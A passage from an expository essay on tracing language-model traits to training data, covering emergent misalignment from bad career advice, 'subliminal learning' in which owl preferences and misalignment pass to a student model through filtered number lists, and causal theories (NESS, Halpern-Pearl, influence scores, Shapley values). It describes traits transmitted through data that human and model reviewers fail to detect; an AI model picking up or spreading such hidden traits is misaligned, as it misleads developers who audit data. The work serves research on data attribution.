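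The choice of examples also mattered. Training on one selected 5% of the data produced misaligned answers up to 60% of the time, and training on another only 20%. Removing a random fifth of the data barely changed the rate, but removing the fifth with the lowest influence scores raised it to almost 55%, and removing the highest-scoring fifth lowered it to about 40%. The low-scoring examples seem to have weakened the trait when mixed with stronger ones, yet training on them alone still misaligned a model. The same examples can therefore strengthen or weaken a trait, depending on what else is in the data.

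It isn't clear why more bad advice would make a model less broadly misaligned. With more examples, the model may learn more precisely when to give bad advice, and so give it less in other situations. Dubiński and colleagues' results are compatible with this. On one of their questions, with the Python instruction in place, misalignment peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and then fell as the share grew.

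These results limit what a developer can conclude from a successful sufficiency test. If T(R) is 60% and T(D) is 45%, she can't say that R contributes 60 points, or even 45, to the model trained on everything. The results also cast doubt on an assumption behind the simple formulas for PN and PS, that adding documents never prevents the trait.

### Documents that never mention the trait

A set of documents can be sufficient without containing anything a reader would connect with the trait. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that did not fit a strict number format and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the "student", on the rest. The student then named owls as its favourite animal much more often than before fine-tuning.

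The control was a student trained on numbers from a teacher with no favourite animal. In the main comparison in the 2026 *Nature* version, students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, while control students did so 12% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). Cloud and colleagues also transmitted misalignment through lists of numbers, even after removing numbers with bad associations such as 666. They read many examples themselves and had language models look for hidden traits, but neither method reliably found any.

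A developer searching the training data for owls would pass over every one of these documents, although together they are sufficient for the preference.

But they are sufficient only for some starting models. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, gave the preference to a student based on the same model but not to one based on Qwen2.5. The preference did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which Cloud and colleagues attribute to the two models probably sharing an earlier checkpoint. They also proved that if teacher and student start from the same weights, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the student moves far enough for the trait to show in its answers.

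Two papers from 2026 give conflicting descriptions of the effect. Both used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by freezing a model's original weights and training a small addition to them. The rank of the addition limits how complex a change the model can learn.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, attribute the transfer to a steering vector, a fixed quantity added to a model's internal activations to shift its behaviour. On their account, instructing the teacher to love owls has nearly the same effect as adding such a vector. The teacher's numbers carry slight traces of the vector, and the student learns a similar one by imitating them. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, the preference hardly transferred. When they added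 the vector to a teacher that had no instruction, the preference transferred. Across 16 animals, the preferences that transferred well were generally those that a vector could induce directly in the original model.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, emphasise that the effect is fragile. It was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks, weaker at higher and lower ones, and absent when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message. At one rank, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt from its training, but in only 12.9% without one. The original model mentioned them in 8.9%.

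The results conflict less than the titles suggest. Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning only with low-rank training, although the vector was still copied, more weakly and less consistently, when they trained all the weights. They explain how the transfer happens, and Nief and colleagues show how narrow the conditions for it are. It is hard to say how far either account applies to the original GPT results, because OpenAI doesn't disclose the details of its fine-tuning service.

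### From "could produce it" to "did produce it"

Suppose the developer finds that the transcripts alone produce the habit at full strength. She still doesn't know whether they produced it in the chatbot already in use, because its training data also included the forum posts and perhaps many other sources that would pass the same test. For the career-advice data, a random 5% was enough, so if the dataset were divided at random into twenty parts, nearly every part would probably pass. One successful test therefore doesn't show that this part, and not the other nineteen, misaligned the model trained on all of them.

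Running the same test on random sets of the same size is a useful check. If those sets produce the trait just as well, the result is evidence more about the data as a whole than about the transcripts. Paulo and colleagues included such random sets, so they could tell that some examples were unusually potent and that most were potent enough. It also helps to match the original training conditions, including the transcripts' share of the data.

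The starting model may also have had the disposition already, in which case fine-tuning only brought it out, or "elicited" it. Wang and colleagues found evidence of this by separating GPT-4o's internal activity into "features", patterns that respond to particular kinds of text. The feature with the most control over emergent misalignment responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Strengthening this feature in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers without fine-tuning, and weakening it in the misaligned models improved their answers.

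Wang and colleagues suggest that models learn a range of characters during pretraining, some of them malicious, and that training on bad advice amplifies the malicious ones. If so, bad advice is sufficient to produce the trait only in a model that has already learned such characters, and the trait also comes partly from the pretraining texts in which they appear. Testing this directly would require a model pretrained without those texts. Training on coding examples alone can give a model general assistant traits, perhaps also because it elicits traits learned in pretraining.

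Further evidence suggests that the starting model matters. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity on the test prompts before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. Paulo and colleagues found that the same bad advice misaligned every model they tried from the Olmo, Qwen and Llama families, but the most influential examples differed between families and between sizes. A developer who tests the transcripts on a different model from the one she is investigating may therefore judge correctly whether the dataset produces the trait but misidentify the documents that matter most.

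Failing the test doesn't rule documents out either. Pearl gives the example of a person who shoots at someone from 1,000 metres away. Such shots very rarely hit, so the probability of sufficiency is low, but if this one hit, it still killed the victim. Similarly, a batch of transcripts might produce the habit in only one training run out of twenty, and the chatbot in question might have come from that run.

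## The redundancy view: many sources, each of them enough

Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, argue that a cause need not be necessary for its effect. They use the case of two fires that start in different places, merge, and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. If a cause had to be necessary, neither fire would be a cause, because the other would have burned the house anyway. That seems absurd, since nothing else burned it.

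Training data may often resemble the two fires. Large collections of text contain many near-repeats, and people tend to comfort each other in the same few phrases. Several batches of text might therefore each be enough to teach a chatbot to say "your feelings are valid". Paulo and colleagues' career advice seems to be a real case, because a random twentieth of the examples misaligned a model about as much as the whole set. On the redundancy view, each batch is a cause of the trait even though deleting any one would change nothing.

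Wright and Puppe object to saving the removal test by describing the effect in more detail, because this can turn anything into a cause. In the house example, the second fire would count as necessary because the debris would have formed a different pattern without it. But if the effect is "the injury of a person in a hat", the hat becomes necessary too. Similarly, almost every training document is necessary for a model's exact weights, including a Python manual that has nothing to do with comforting people. The manual still doesn't explain where the trait came from, since the model would have the same trait without it.

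Another response is that the two fires together caused the loss, though neither did individually. Wright and Puppe find this illogical, and add that testing the fires as a group can also count irrelevant things as causes. The house would have survived if the two fires and a passing car had all been absent, but the car had nothing to do with the loss. Similarly, a removal test on too large a group of documents can include some that had nothing to do with the trait.

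### INUS and NESS

The philosopher J. L. Mackie proposed a weaker kind of necessity. When investigators say that a short circuit caused a house fire, they know that something else could have started one, and that the short circuit would not have started a fire without flammable material nearby or with a sprinkler overhead. *Causes and Conditions* (Mackie, 1965) calls such a cause an "insufficient but necessary part of a condition which is itself unnecessary but sufficient", or an INUS condition. A is an INUS condition of an effect if the effect occurs exactly when (A and X) or Y holds, and neither A nor X is enough by itself.

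In the four-document example, the habit appears if the data include both transcripts or both forum posts. The transcript C1 is therefore an INUS condition of the habit, where X is the other transcript, C2, and Y is the pair of posts.

Mackie adds that causal claims are relative to a "causal field", the background we take for granted when we ask the question. Radiation may explain why a man developed skin cancer this year and not earlier, but not why he developed it when other men with the same exposure didn't. For a language model, the field normally includes the starting model and the training procedure. If we ask why one chatbot validates feelings and another built on the same pretrained model doesn't, the shared pretraining data can't explain the difference, however much they contributed to both chatbots.

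Mackie thinks that "A caused P" usually implies not just that A was an INUS condition of P, but also that every sufficient condition present included A. When lightning and a tramp's cigarette set fire to the same straw at the same moment, neither meets this second requirement. Mackie accepts this result because he thinks we would ordinarily hesitate to say that either caused the fire, but he leaves us free to adopt a rule that counts both as causes.

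Legal theorists adopted such a rule. In 1959, H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré defined a causally relevant factor as one needed to complete a jointly sufficient set of conditions. Wright (1985), in *Causation in Tort Law*, developed this into the NESS test, on which a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set. The set can include only conditions that actually obtained, but it need not include all of them. One fire forms a sufficient set with the house, oxygen, wind and fuel, and the rest of that set would not burn the house without it. The same is true of the other fire, so both are causes. According to Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, most scholars consider the test an improvement on Hart and Honoré's work.

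All four documents in the example pass the NESS test, because each belongs to a pair that would be insufficient without it. The Python manual doesn't pass, because if it is added to the two transcripts, the resulting set is still sufficient without it.

The test is harder to apply when contributions differ in size. Suppose that 200 documents are enough to teach the habit, and the data contain 200 transcripts from a counselling service and 100 posts from a forum. The service's transcripts are both necessary and sufficient, and the forum seems to add nothing. Wright and Puppe disagree about such cases. Wright would count the forum as a cause, because the service supplied at least 100 documents and the forum's 100 complete the set. Puppe would not, because the service's contribution was enough by itself. For training data, the dispute depends on treating each source as a single unit. If the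 units are individual documents and all 300 are interchangeable, each post belongs to a minimal sufficient set with 199 others. It then passes the test without the service's contribution having to be described as "at least 100" documents.

People's intuitions about the two fires also differ. Wright and Puppe say that almost everyone regards both as causes, and they criticise Lewis for dismissing such cases. Mackie may hesitate partly because of the wording, since "it caused the fire" suggests that nothing else did. Calling each fire a cause is much easier to accept.

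### Dependence after other changes

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl kept the idea of dependence but allowed other facts to be changed before testing for it. *Causes and Explanations* sets out their theory of actual causation, which represents a situation as variables and equations that determine some variables from others. In the house example, the equation is that the house burns if either fire reaches it. To test one fire, we suppose that the other never started. The house then burns if the first fire is present and survives if it is absent, so the first fire is a cause. The same test shows that the other fire is also a cause.

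The same test works for documents. Suppose a developer removes the transcripts and the trait remains. She can then train one model without the forum posts and another without the posts or the transcripts. If the first model has the trait and the second doesn't, the trait depends on the transcripts once the posts are gone, so the transcripts count as a cause. This takes only two more training runs, though she has to know which other source to remove.

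Allowing any change to the other facts makes some odd things count as causes. In an election that candidate A wins by 17 votes to 2, the two voters for B are not causes of A's victory. But if there is a third candidate, C, who gets no votes, both become causes under the original theory. If eight of A's voters had chosen C, A would have led C by only 9 to 8. If one of B's voters had also chosen C, the result would have been a tie, so in that case A's victory depends on that person voting for B.

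Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, avoids this by allowing other facts to be held as they actually were, but not changed. B's voters are then no longer causes, but each fire is now only part of a cause, the pair of fires. If the only variables are which documents are present and whether the trait appears, the causes are the successful removals that include no unnecessary documents. In the four-document example, these are the four pairs of one transcript and one post, so every document is part of a cause. The passing car and the Python manual are not part of any cause, because the removal would work without them.

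Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to show that any one definition is right, only that it is useful. The choice of definition may matter less than it seems, because *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern 2008) gives conditions under which a version of the NESS test agrees with the Halpern–Pearl theory. Those conditions hold in all the examples that he and Pearl had considered.

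### Sufficient sets and successful removals

Sufficiency and dependence are precisely related in a simple case. Suppose a trait is either present or absent, adding documents never removes it, and the starting model lacks it but the model trained on all the data has it. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any document from it makes it insufficient. Removing documents from the full data then eliminates the trait exactly when the removed documents include at least one from every minimal sufficient set.

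The proof has two parts:

- A removal that leaves one of the minimal sufficient sets whole fails, because the other remaining documents can't take the trait away.
- Suppose a removal fails. The remaining documents are then sufficient. Discard them one at a time for as long as the rest are still sufficient. The process must stop before the documents run out, because the starting model lacks the trait, and where it stops is a minimal sufficient set. The removal took nothing from that set.

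A single document is therefore necessary exactly when it belongs to every minimal sufficient set. Mackie illustrates this with a cricket match. An injured player can neither bat nor keep wicket, and his substitute drops a vital catch. Either the missing batsman or the dropped catch would have been enough to lose the match, but the injury caused both, so the team would have won without the injury.

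Suppose a trait's minimal sufficient sets, drawn from five documents, are {a, b}, {c} and {d, e}. No document is in all three sets, so none is necessary. Preventing the trait requires removing c, either a or b, and either d or e. The smallest sets that work are therefore {a, c, d}, {a, c, e}, {b, c, d} and {b, c, e}. Removing a, b and c fails because d and e remain, and together they are sufficient.

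How much the sets overlap matters more than how many there are. If the minimal sufficient sets were {a, b}, {b, c} and {b, d}, removing b alone would eliminate the trait. At the other extreme, if the data contain N interchangeable documents and any m of them are enough to produce the trait, eliminating it requires removing at least N − m + 1. For instance, if any 295 of Paulo and colleagues' 5,900 examples were enough, 5,606 would have to be removed. A filter that caught 90% would leave 590, twice as many as are needed to produce the trait.

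The result fails when some data suppress the trait. Suppose a model learns to validate feelings when its data contain more validating transcripts than brisk ones. Its data consist of two validating transcripts, v₁ and v₂, and one brisk transcript, s. The minimal sufficient sets are {v₁} and {v₂}, so the rule predicts that removing v₁ alone won't eliminate the trait. But it does, because one transcript of each kind remains. Removing something from every minimal sufficient set still eliminates the trait, since the second part of the proof doesn't use the assumption about added data, but smaller removals may also be enough.

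Real data can contain such documents, as Paulo and colleagues' low-scoring examples suggest. The rule is therefore a guide to what redundancy can do, but using it to calculate how many documents a developer must delete would be risky.

### Preemption and joint causation

Both fires count as causes only if they reach the house together. If one burns the house down before the other arrives, which is called preemption, only the earlier fire is a cause, although the later one would have been enough. The NESS test gives the right answer because any sufficient set containing the later fire must also include the house still standing when that fire arrives, and the house had already burned down.

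Training can work in a similar way. The size of each update depends on how far the model's predictions are from the text. Once the model gives "your feelings are valid" a probability close to 1 wherever the phrase occurs, another example of it changes very little. If the model trains on the transcripts first, it may learn the whole habit from them and learn nothing more about it from the forum posts.

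We can't use T(S) to distinguish this from redundancy, because in both cases the trait score is high after training on either source alone and after training with either one removed. The cases differ in what happened during the original run.

Halpern and Pearl handle preemption by adding variables for the intermediate steps. In their example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits it first. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and suppose Suzy had not thrown, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. No fact we could hold fixed would make the bottle's survival depend on Billy's throw. For a language model, the corresponding step is whether each source changed the trait score when the model trained on it. Researchers can measure this if they save copies of the model during training.

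In joint causation, by contrast, many documents each add a little and none is enough on its own. Suppose that ten equal sources together raise the share of validating answers from 10% to 80%. The table shows what a developer would find if she trained on only some of the sources.

| How the sources work | One source | Five sources | Nine sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each is enough (redundancy or preemption) | 80% | 80% | 80% |
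| Each adds 7 points | 17% | 45% | 73% |
| Any six are enough, fewer do nothing | 10% | 10% | 80% |

Removing a single source is the least informative of these tests. It can't distinguish a case where any one source is enough from a case where six are needed, since the score stays at 80% in both. If 1,000 documents contributed equally to the 70 points, removing one would lower the score by 0.07 points, too little to detect among the random differences between runs. A developer who finds no effect from single removals therefore can't conclude that the data are redundant. Training one model on a single source and another on half of the sources gives a much clearer answer. If she doesn't replace the missing sources with neutral text, the shorter training could make redundant sources look like joint causes.

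If any six of ten sources are enough to produce a trait, no single source is necessary, and removing any one leaves the trait in place. But the data are not redundant in the sense used here, because two separate sets that each produce the trait would take twelve sources.

To tell redundancy from preemption, the developer needs to look at the saved copies of the model. If all the transcripts came before the posts and the score reached 80% before the first post, the transcripts taught the habit. If both kinds arrived in random order, both probably contributed to the early rise. Early documents then preempt late ones, whichever source they came from, and a document that taught the model something in one run may arrive too late to do so in another. One whole source is more likely to preempt another when the two belong to different stages of training, such as mid-training and SFT, though low scores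 from before SFT are hard to interpret.

She can also repeat the run with the same seed and order but with the later documents' updates switched off. If the score follows the same path, those documents had no effect on the trait in the original run. If it reaches 80% and then falls, they were maintaining the trait. The fire example has no equivalent, because a burnt house stays burnt. Switching off the early documents instead should delay the trait until the model learns it from later ones. Chen and colleagues' masking experiment delayed induction heads in this way, which fits preemption better than joint causation.

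### Too many causes

The main objection to the redundancy view is that it can give a common trait a very large number of causes. If any 50 of 1,000 similar transcripts would teach the habit, all 1,000 pass the NESS test. A developer who wants to know where the habit came from then gets a list of 1,000 documents, even though removing any one of them would have left the habit in place. Documents that belong to no minimal sufficient set still don't count as causes.

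One reply is that causes differ in degree. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the effect depend on that cause. Something that isn't a cause has degree 0.

Their main example is a vote among 11 people. If the winner gets all 11 votes, five other voters have to switch sides before one more switch would change the result. So k = 5, and each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the winner gets 6 votes to 5, any of the six could have changed the result alone, so k = 0 and each has degree 1.

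For a given document, k is the smallest number of other documents a developer would have to remove before removing the given one made a difference. In the four-document example, removing C1 makes a difference once F1 is gone, so C1's degree of responsibility is 1/2. With 1,000 interchangeable transcripts of which any 50 are enough, each transcript has degree 1/951. So the objection is right that all the transcripts are causes, but each has a very small degree of responsibility. A document that the trait depends on has degree 1.

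If adding data never weakens the trait, a document's degree also follows from the result about removals. It is 1 divided by the size of the smallest successful removal that includes the document and would fail if that document were kept. In the example with {a, b}, {c} and {d, e}, all five documents have degree 1/3.

One limit of the measure is that documents a and c have the same degree, even though c would produce the trait by itself and a would not. The degree reflects how far a document is from being necessary, and Chockler and Halpern themselves suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

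The degrees aren't shares of a total either. They add up to 11/6 in the 11–0 vote and to 6 in the 6–5 vote. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) warns that the degree doesn't behave like a probability, even though it lies between 0 and 1. Adding up documents' degrees would be the wrong way to divide credit for a trait among them.

Chockler and Halpern also point out that someone who casts the only vote in an election has degree of responsibility 1, and so does each of the 100 people on the winning side of a 100–99 vote, although responsibility seems more diffuse in the larger election. As a possible remedy, they mention the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who produced it.

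The other problem is that the degree ignores the size of each cause. Suppose one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch that can bear 999, another dumps 100 pounds, and the porch collapses. Chockler and Halpern give both people degree 1/2, apparently by mistake, since the porch would have held if either load had been missing and their definition therefore gives 1. They propose weighting each cause, so that its degree is its own weight divided by that weight plus the weight of the other changes needed. Both people still have degree 1 under this proposal, because no other changes are needed, but weighting does help when the causes are redundant. If a batch of 900 transcripts and a batch of 100 posts would each be enough to teach the habit, weighting them by size gives 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 1/2 each.

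Degrees of responsibility also depend on what counts as one document. Suppose one transcript and one forum post would each produce the habit on its own, so that both have degree 1/2. If the data contain ten copies of the transcript, the post's degree falls to 1/11, even though the post would still be enough. Counting the copies as one source restores the 1/2. In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) discuss how to choose the variables in a causal model, and accept that judgments of actual causation are partly subjective because they depend on that choice. Anyone who reports a degree of responsibility for training data should therefore say whether the unit is a document, a group of near-copies or a whole source.

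Nobody knows k for a trait of a large language model. Chockler and Halpern show that computing the degree is hard in general even when all the equations are known, and for a language model each check would require a training run. But a few runs can put an upper limit on the degree. If a developer finds n non-overlapping sets of documents that each produce the trait, eliminating the trait requires removing at least one document from each set, so no document can have a degree above 1/n. For example, if a dataset were split into twenty parts and every part passed the sufficiency test, no document in it could have a degree above 1/20. This limit again assumes that added data never weaken the trait.

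## Why a few documents can score high and still be removed without effect

Because retraining is expensive, a developer who wants to know where a model's habit of saying "your feelings are valid" came from will usually begin with influence scores, which she can compute from the finished model. Suppose twenty documents score far higher than all the others. Even if every score is accurate, she can't conclude that the habit would disappear without those twenty. When she deletes them and retrains, she may find it almost as strong as before.

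### What an influence score measures

Training looks for the weights θ that minimise the total loss, which adds up how badly the model predicts each document. Now suppose that one document d counts slightly more in that sum, with a weight of 1 + ε instead of 1. The best weights shift a little, and the trait score shifts with them. The influence score is the rate at which the trait score changes as ε increases from zero:

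score(d) = −∇φ(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(d, θ),

where ℓ(d, θ) is the model's loss on d and φ(θ) is its trait score. The formula has three parts:

- ∇ℓ(d, θ) is the gradient of the loss on d. Moving the weights in the opposite direction, hence the minus sign, makes the model predict d better.
- H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the total loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. Multiplying by its inverse converts the pull of d into a shift in the weights. The shift is small wherever the other documents hold the weights firmly in place.
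- ∇φ(θ) is the direction in which the trait score rises fastest. Multiplying it by the shift gives the change in the trait.

Removing d reduces its weight from 1 to 0, so T(D) − T(D without d) should roughly equal score(d). This estimate takes the effect of removing a tiny amount of weight and extends it in a straight line to full removal, as Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) explain in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*. The score is a slope, and its value depends on where we measure it. We measure it at the model trained on all the data, so it reflects what a document adds when every other document is present.

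Applying the formula to a trait takes an extra step, because a judge's grade has no gradient. For their bad-advice models, Paulo and colleagues sampled ten answers to each test question and had a judge grade them. They then weighted each answer's gradient by how far its grade was above or below the average for that question. A training example therefore scored high if it pushed the model towards misaligned answers and away from aligned answers to the same question. Calculating H exactly takes too much compute for a large model, so they approximated it with EK-FAC. A method that ignores H and compares the directions of the gradients takes less compute and worked almost as well.

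The scores can be wrong. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (2026) cites several studies in which influence functions poorly predicted the results of retraining for deep models that had not reached a minimum. One proposed explanation is that a retrained model can end up far from the original, whereas the formula describes only small changes to it.

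Scores can also vary by chance. In *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, K and Søgaard (2021) trained small image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights, and the influence scores from different models were almost uncorrelated. Paulo and colleagues, however, found correlations of 0.75 to 0.85 between scores from different training runs, perhaps because the runs all started from the same pretrained model. But even perfectly accurate scores would not solve the developer's problem.

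### Twenty strong documents and 20,000 weak ones

Suppose the data contain twenty strong documents, each with a weight of 10, and 20,000 weak ones, each with a weight of 0.05. These weights measure how much a document teaches the habit. If a model trains on documents with a total weight of e, it shows the habit in a share of its answers equal to

1 − exp(−e/300).

This curve is an illustration and isn't fitted to real data. It rises steeply at first and then flattens, as we would expect if a model learns less from each further example of something it already does.

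| Training data | Total weight | Trait rate |
|---|---|---|
| All documents | 1,200 | 98.2% |
| The 20,000 weak documents | 1,000 | 96.4% |
| The twenty strong documents | 200 | 48.7% |
| 4,000 of the weak documents | 200 | 48.7% |

Removing all twenty strong documents lowers the rate only from 98.2% to 96.4%, even though each scores 200 times higher than a weak one. With all the data present, each unit of weight adds about 0.006 percentage points to the rate, so a strong document scores about 0.06 points and a weak one 0.0003. This gap makes influence look concentrated in a few documents.

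The ranking is correct because each strong document matters 200 times as much as a weak one. But there are 1,000 times as many weak documents, so together they matter five times as much as the strong ones. To halve the trait, the developer would have to remove the twenty strong documents and about 16,000 weak ones, or 80% of the data.

The scores are also low because the trait has little room left to grow. A strong document would raise the rate by 3.3 points if the model had no other data, but by only 0.06 if it were added after all the others. Ranking documents by slope identifies those with the most effect at the margin, but it doesn't predict the effect of removing a whole group, because that moves the model to a different part of the curve.

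### When every score is zero

*When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (Bai and Zhi, 2026) analyses the most extreme kind of redundancy, in which no document stands out. It divides the training data into groups of m interchangeable examples. A model gains ρ from a group if it trains on at least one member, and gains nothing more from the others. If m is at least 2, removing any one example leaves its group represented, so every leave-one-out effect is zero.

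The Shapley value gives a different answer. A document's Shapley value is the change in the trait score when that document is added to the training data, averaged over all possible orders of adding the documents one at a time. The values always add up to T(D) − T(∅), the total effect of the documents on the trait score.

In Bai and Zhi's model, only the first member of a group to be added has an effect, which is ρ. Each of the m members has a 1/m chance of being first, so each has a Shapley value of ρ/m. Suppose that four groups of five documents each add 20 percentage points to a trait. Each of the twenty documents then has a Shapley value of 4 points, an equal share of the trait, but a leave-one-out effect of zero. Judged by leave-one-out effects alone, the data would seem to contain no source for the trait.

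Bai and Zhi's proof concerns a predictor's errors, not a chatbot's traits, and they don't claim that real data meet its assumptions exactly. In real data, near-copies usually add something, and groups differ in size and importance.

Size alone can distort a ranking. In *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization*, Brajovic, Kreplin and Huber (2026) use an example with eight training points in four clusters. A classifier handles the test points near a cluster correctly if it has trained on at least one member. If every cluster is worth 1, the scores are:

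| Cluster size | Leave-one-out effect per point | Shapley value per point |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The clusters matter equally, but the single point ranks first under both measures because it has no substitutes. A document can therefore score high because it is rare, or low because the training data contains many similar documents.

Shapley values divide credit for the trait among the documents, but they don't predict the effect of removing them. In the earlier four-document example, each document has a Shapley value of 1/4, so any two add up to 1/2. Removing both transcripts changes nothing, but removing one transcript and one post eliminates the habit.

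### Adding up scores for a group

Researchers usually score a group by adding up its members' influence scores. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* that this additivity comes from the straight-line approximation, although the effects of retraining do not generally add up. K and Søgaard give an example in which removing either of two similar training points barely moves a classifier's decision boundary, but removing both changes it completely.

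The weighted example shows how large the error can be. All the figures are falls in the trait rate, in percentage points:

| Documents removed | Sum of scores | With interactions | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One strong document | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| All twenty strong documents | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| The twenty and 16,000 weak ones | 6.1 | 16.3 | 49.5 |
| Everything | 7.3 | 22.0 | 98.2 |

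The scores of all 20,020 documents add up to 7.3 points, but removing them all would take away 98.2 points. Adding scores gives a nearly correct estimate of the effect of removing one document, but a far too low estimate for removing most of the data.

To test how much this matters in practice, Koh and colleagues trained logistic regression classifiers on five datasets and built 1,700 groups of examples from each, ranging from 0.25% to 25% of the dataset. They chose groups whose members were similar or influential, to make the approximation fail. The sums were often far from the true effects and usually too low, but they ranked the groups well, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99.

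They also showed why duplicates cause underestimates. If a group consists of k copies of one example, the effect of removing it is approximately

sum of scores / (1 − kc),

where c is the share that one copy contributes to holding the model in place in the relevant direction. With ten copies that each contribute 9%, the denominator is 0.1, so the effect is ten times the sum. If other data hold the model in place just as well, c is small and the sum is nearly right. Two groups with the same sum can therefore have very different effects. Koh and colleagues even constructed cases in which the prediction had the wrong sign, so the good rankings they found are a fact about their datasets and not a general rule.

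Heo and colleagues found much less reliable rankings for groups of similar examples in a mix of simple models and neural networks. The correlation between the sums and the results of retraining ranged from strong to almost zero. To correct this, they add a term for every pair of examples in the group, which is large when both examples push the model in the same direction. The term improved the correlation in all six settings, by up to 0.67. The third column of the table above shows the same kind of correction for the weighted example. The correction closes most of the gap for the twenty strong documents, but the estimate is still far too low when most of the data are removed.

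Ignoring interactions can also lead to a poor choice of training data. When Heo and colleagues selected 5% of a collection of about 270,000 instruction examples to teach Llama 3.1 8B school mathematics, the examples with the highest individual scores gave an accuracy of 19%. A random 5% gave 47%, and a selection that accounted for overlap between examples gave 53%. On smaller image datasets, they found that the same failure occurred because the selected examples came almost entirely from a few classes. So a high-scoring group isn't necessarily sufficient either, at least for a skill that requires varied examples.

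### Searching for the smallest removal

If scores don't identify a set of documents whose removal would eliminate a trait, a developer can search for one directly. *Datamodels* defines the "data support" of a test image as the smallest set of training images whose removal makes the classifier get that image wrong on average. Ilyas and colleagues searched for these sets with a formula that predicts the model's output from the list of training images. For a fifth of the 300 test images examined, they estimated a support of fewer than 40 images, or 0.08% of the training set. These estimates are upper limits, since a smaller set might also work.

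Some individual predictions depend on very few examples. A trait is probably harder to remove by deleting a few documents, because it appears across many prompts and the model's response to each may depend on different documents.

Later work treats the search as an optimisation problem. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) studies how to find the k examples that would change the model most if removed together. There are too many possible sets to try them all, so researchers use shortcuts that build a set step by step.

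One shortcut, from *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (2023), adds up the estimated effects of single removals until the total is large enough to reverse a prediction, and fails if the total never gets that large. In the weighted example, there is a set whose removal halves the trait, but this method would not find it because all the scores add up to only 7.3 points.

Recalculating the scores after each removal helps. In the four-document example, the first choice is a guess, but once C1 is gone, the new scores would identify the forum posts. With 1,000 interchangeable documents, however, the search would have to remove 999 without guidance before any score rose above zero. Eliminating a trait requires breaking every minimal sufficient set, and single effects can't guide the search until most of those sets are broken.

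The best set of one size also doesn't always contain the best set of a smaller size. Brajovic and colleagues selected the best 5%, 10% and 15% of a photo collection to keep, and each selection did well only at its own size. A single ranking can't represent this, because its top 20 documents are always part of its top 100.

### Near-duplicates and memorisation

In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of redundancy in a language model. They collected 1,000 unique questions with answers and another 100 that each appeared in five versions. One version had the original answer, and each of the other four had one token replaced at random. They then trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model GPT-Neo 1,000 times, each time on a random half of these 1,500 records.

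With so many models, they could measure a record's influence on itself by comparing models that trained on it with those that did not. They also gave each model the questions and used BLEU, a measure of overlapping phrases that runs from 0 to 1, to score how closely its answers matched the originals.

| | Unique records | Records with near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Influence of the record on itself | 1.410 | 0.495 |
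| Match with the original answer (BLEU) | 0.070 | 0.363 |
| Largest influence divided by second largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |

When a record had near-duplicates in the training data, its influence on itself fell by about two thirds, but the models' answers matched the original about five times as well. A developer who looked only at self-influence would wrongly conclude that the models had memorised these records less.

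Much of the drop comes from training each model on a random half of the data. A model that did not train on a particular version had only a 1 in 16 chance of also missing the other four, so most of the comparison models had trained on something nearly identical. Brajovic and colleagues' analysis implies that five perfectly interchangeable records would each have one sixteenth of the influence of a unique one. The actual figure was about a third, presumably because each extra version still helped the model learn the answer.

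The last row of the table suggests that when the most influential document scores barely higher than the next, the developer should look for near-copies. In a standard photo collection, Meeus and colleagues found that the image with the smallest lead had a near-duplicate with almost exactly the same influence. This check identifies redundancy only among documents that resemble each other, so two very different sources that teach the same habit would be harder to spot.

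### Graded influence in bad advice

In a study of bad career advice, Paulo and colleagues ranked the training examples by influence score, divided them into ten equal groups and trained a separate model on each. Misalignment generally rose from the lowest-scoring group to the highest, with a few reversals. Compared with a random tenth of the data, the lowest group produced about 20 points less misalignment and the highest about 20 points more. Influence therefore varied gradually across the whole dataset and did not come only from a few powerful examples.

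The highest-scoring examples tended to be blatantly wrong. In one, the assistant told a user to explain a career gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. In another, near the bottom of the ranking, it recommended a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. But obvious wrongness only partly explained the scores, and selecting examples by wrongness changed the misalignment rate less than selecting them by influence.

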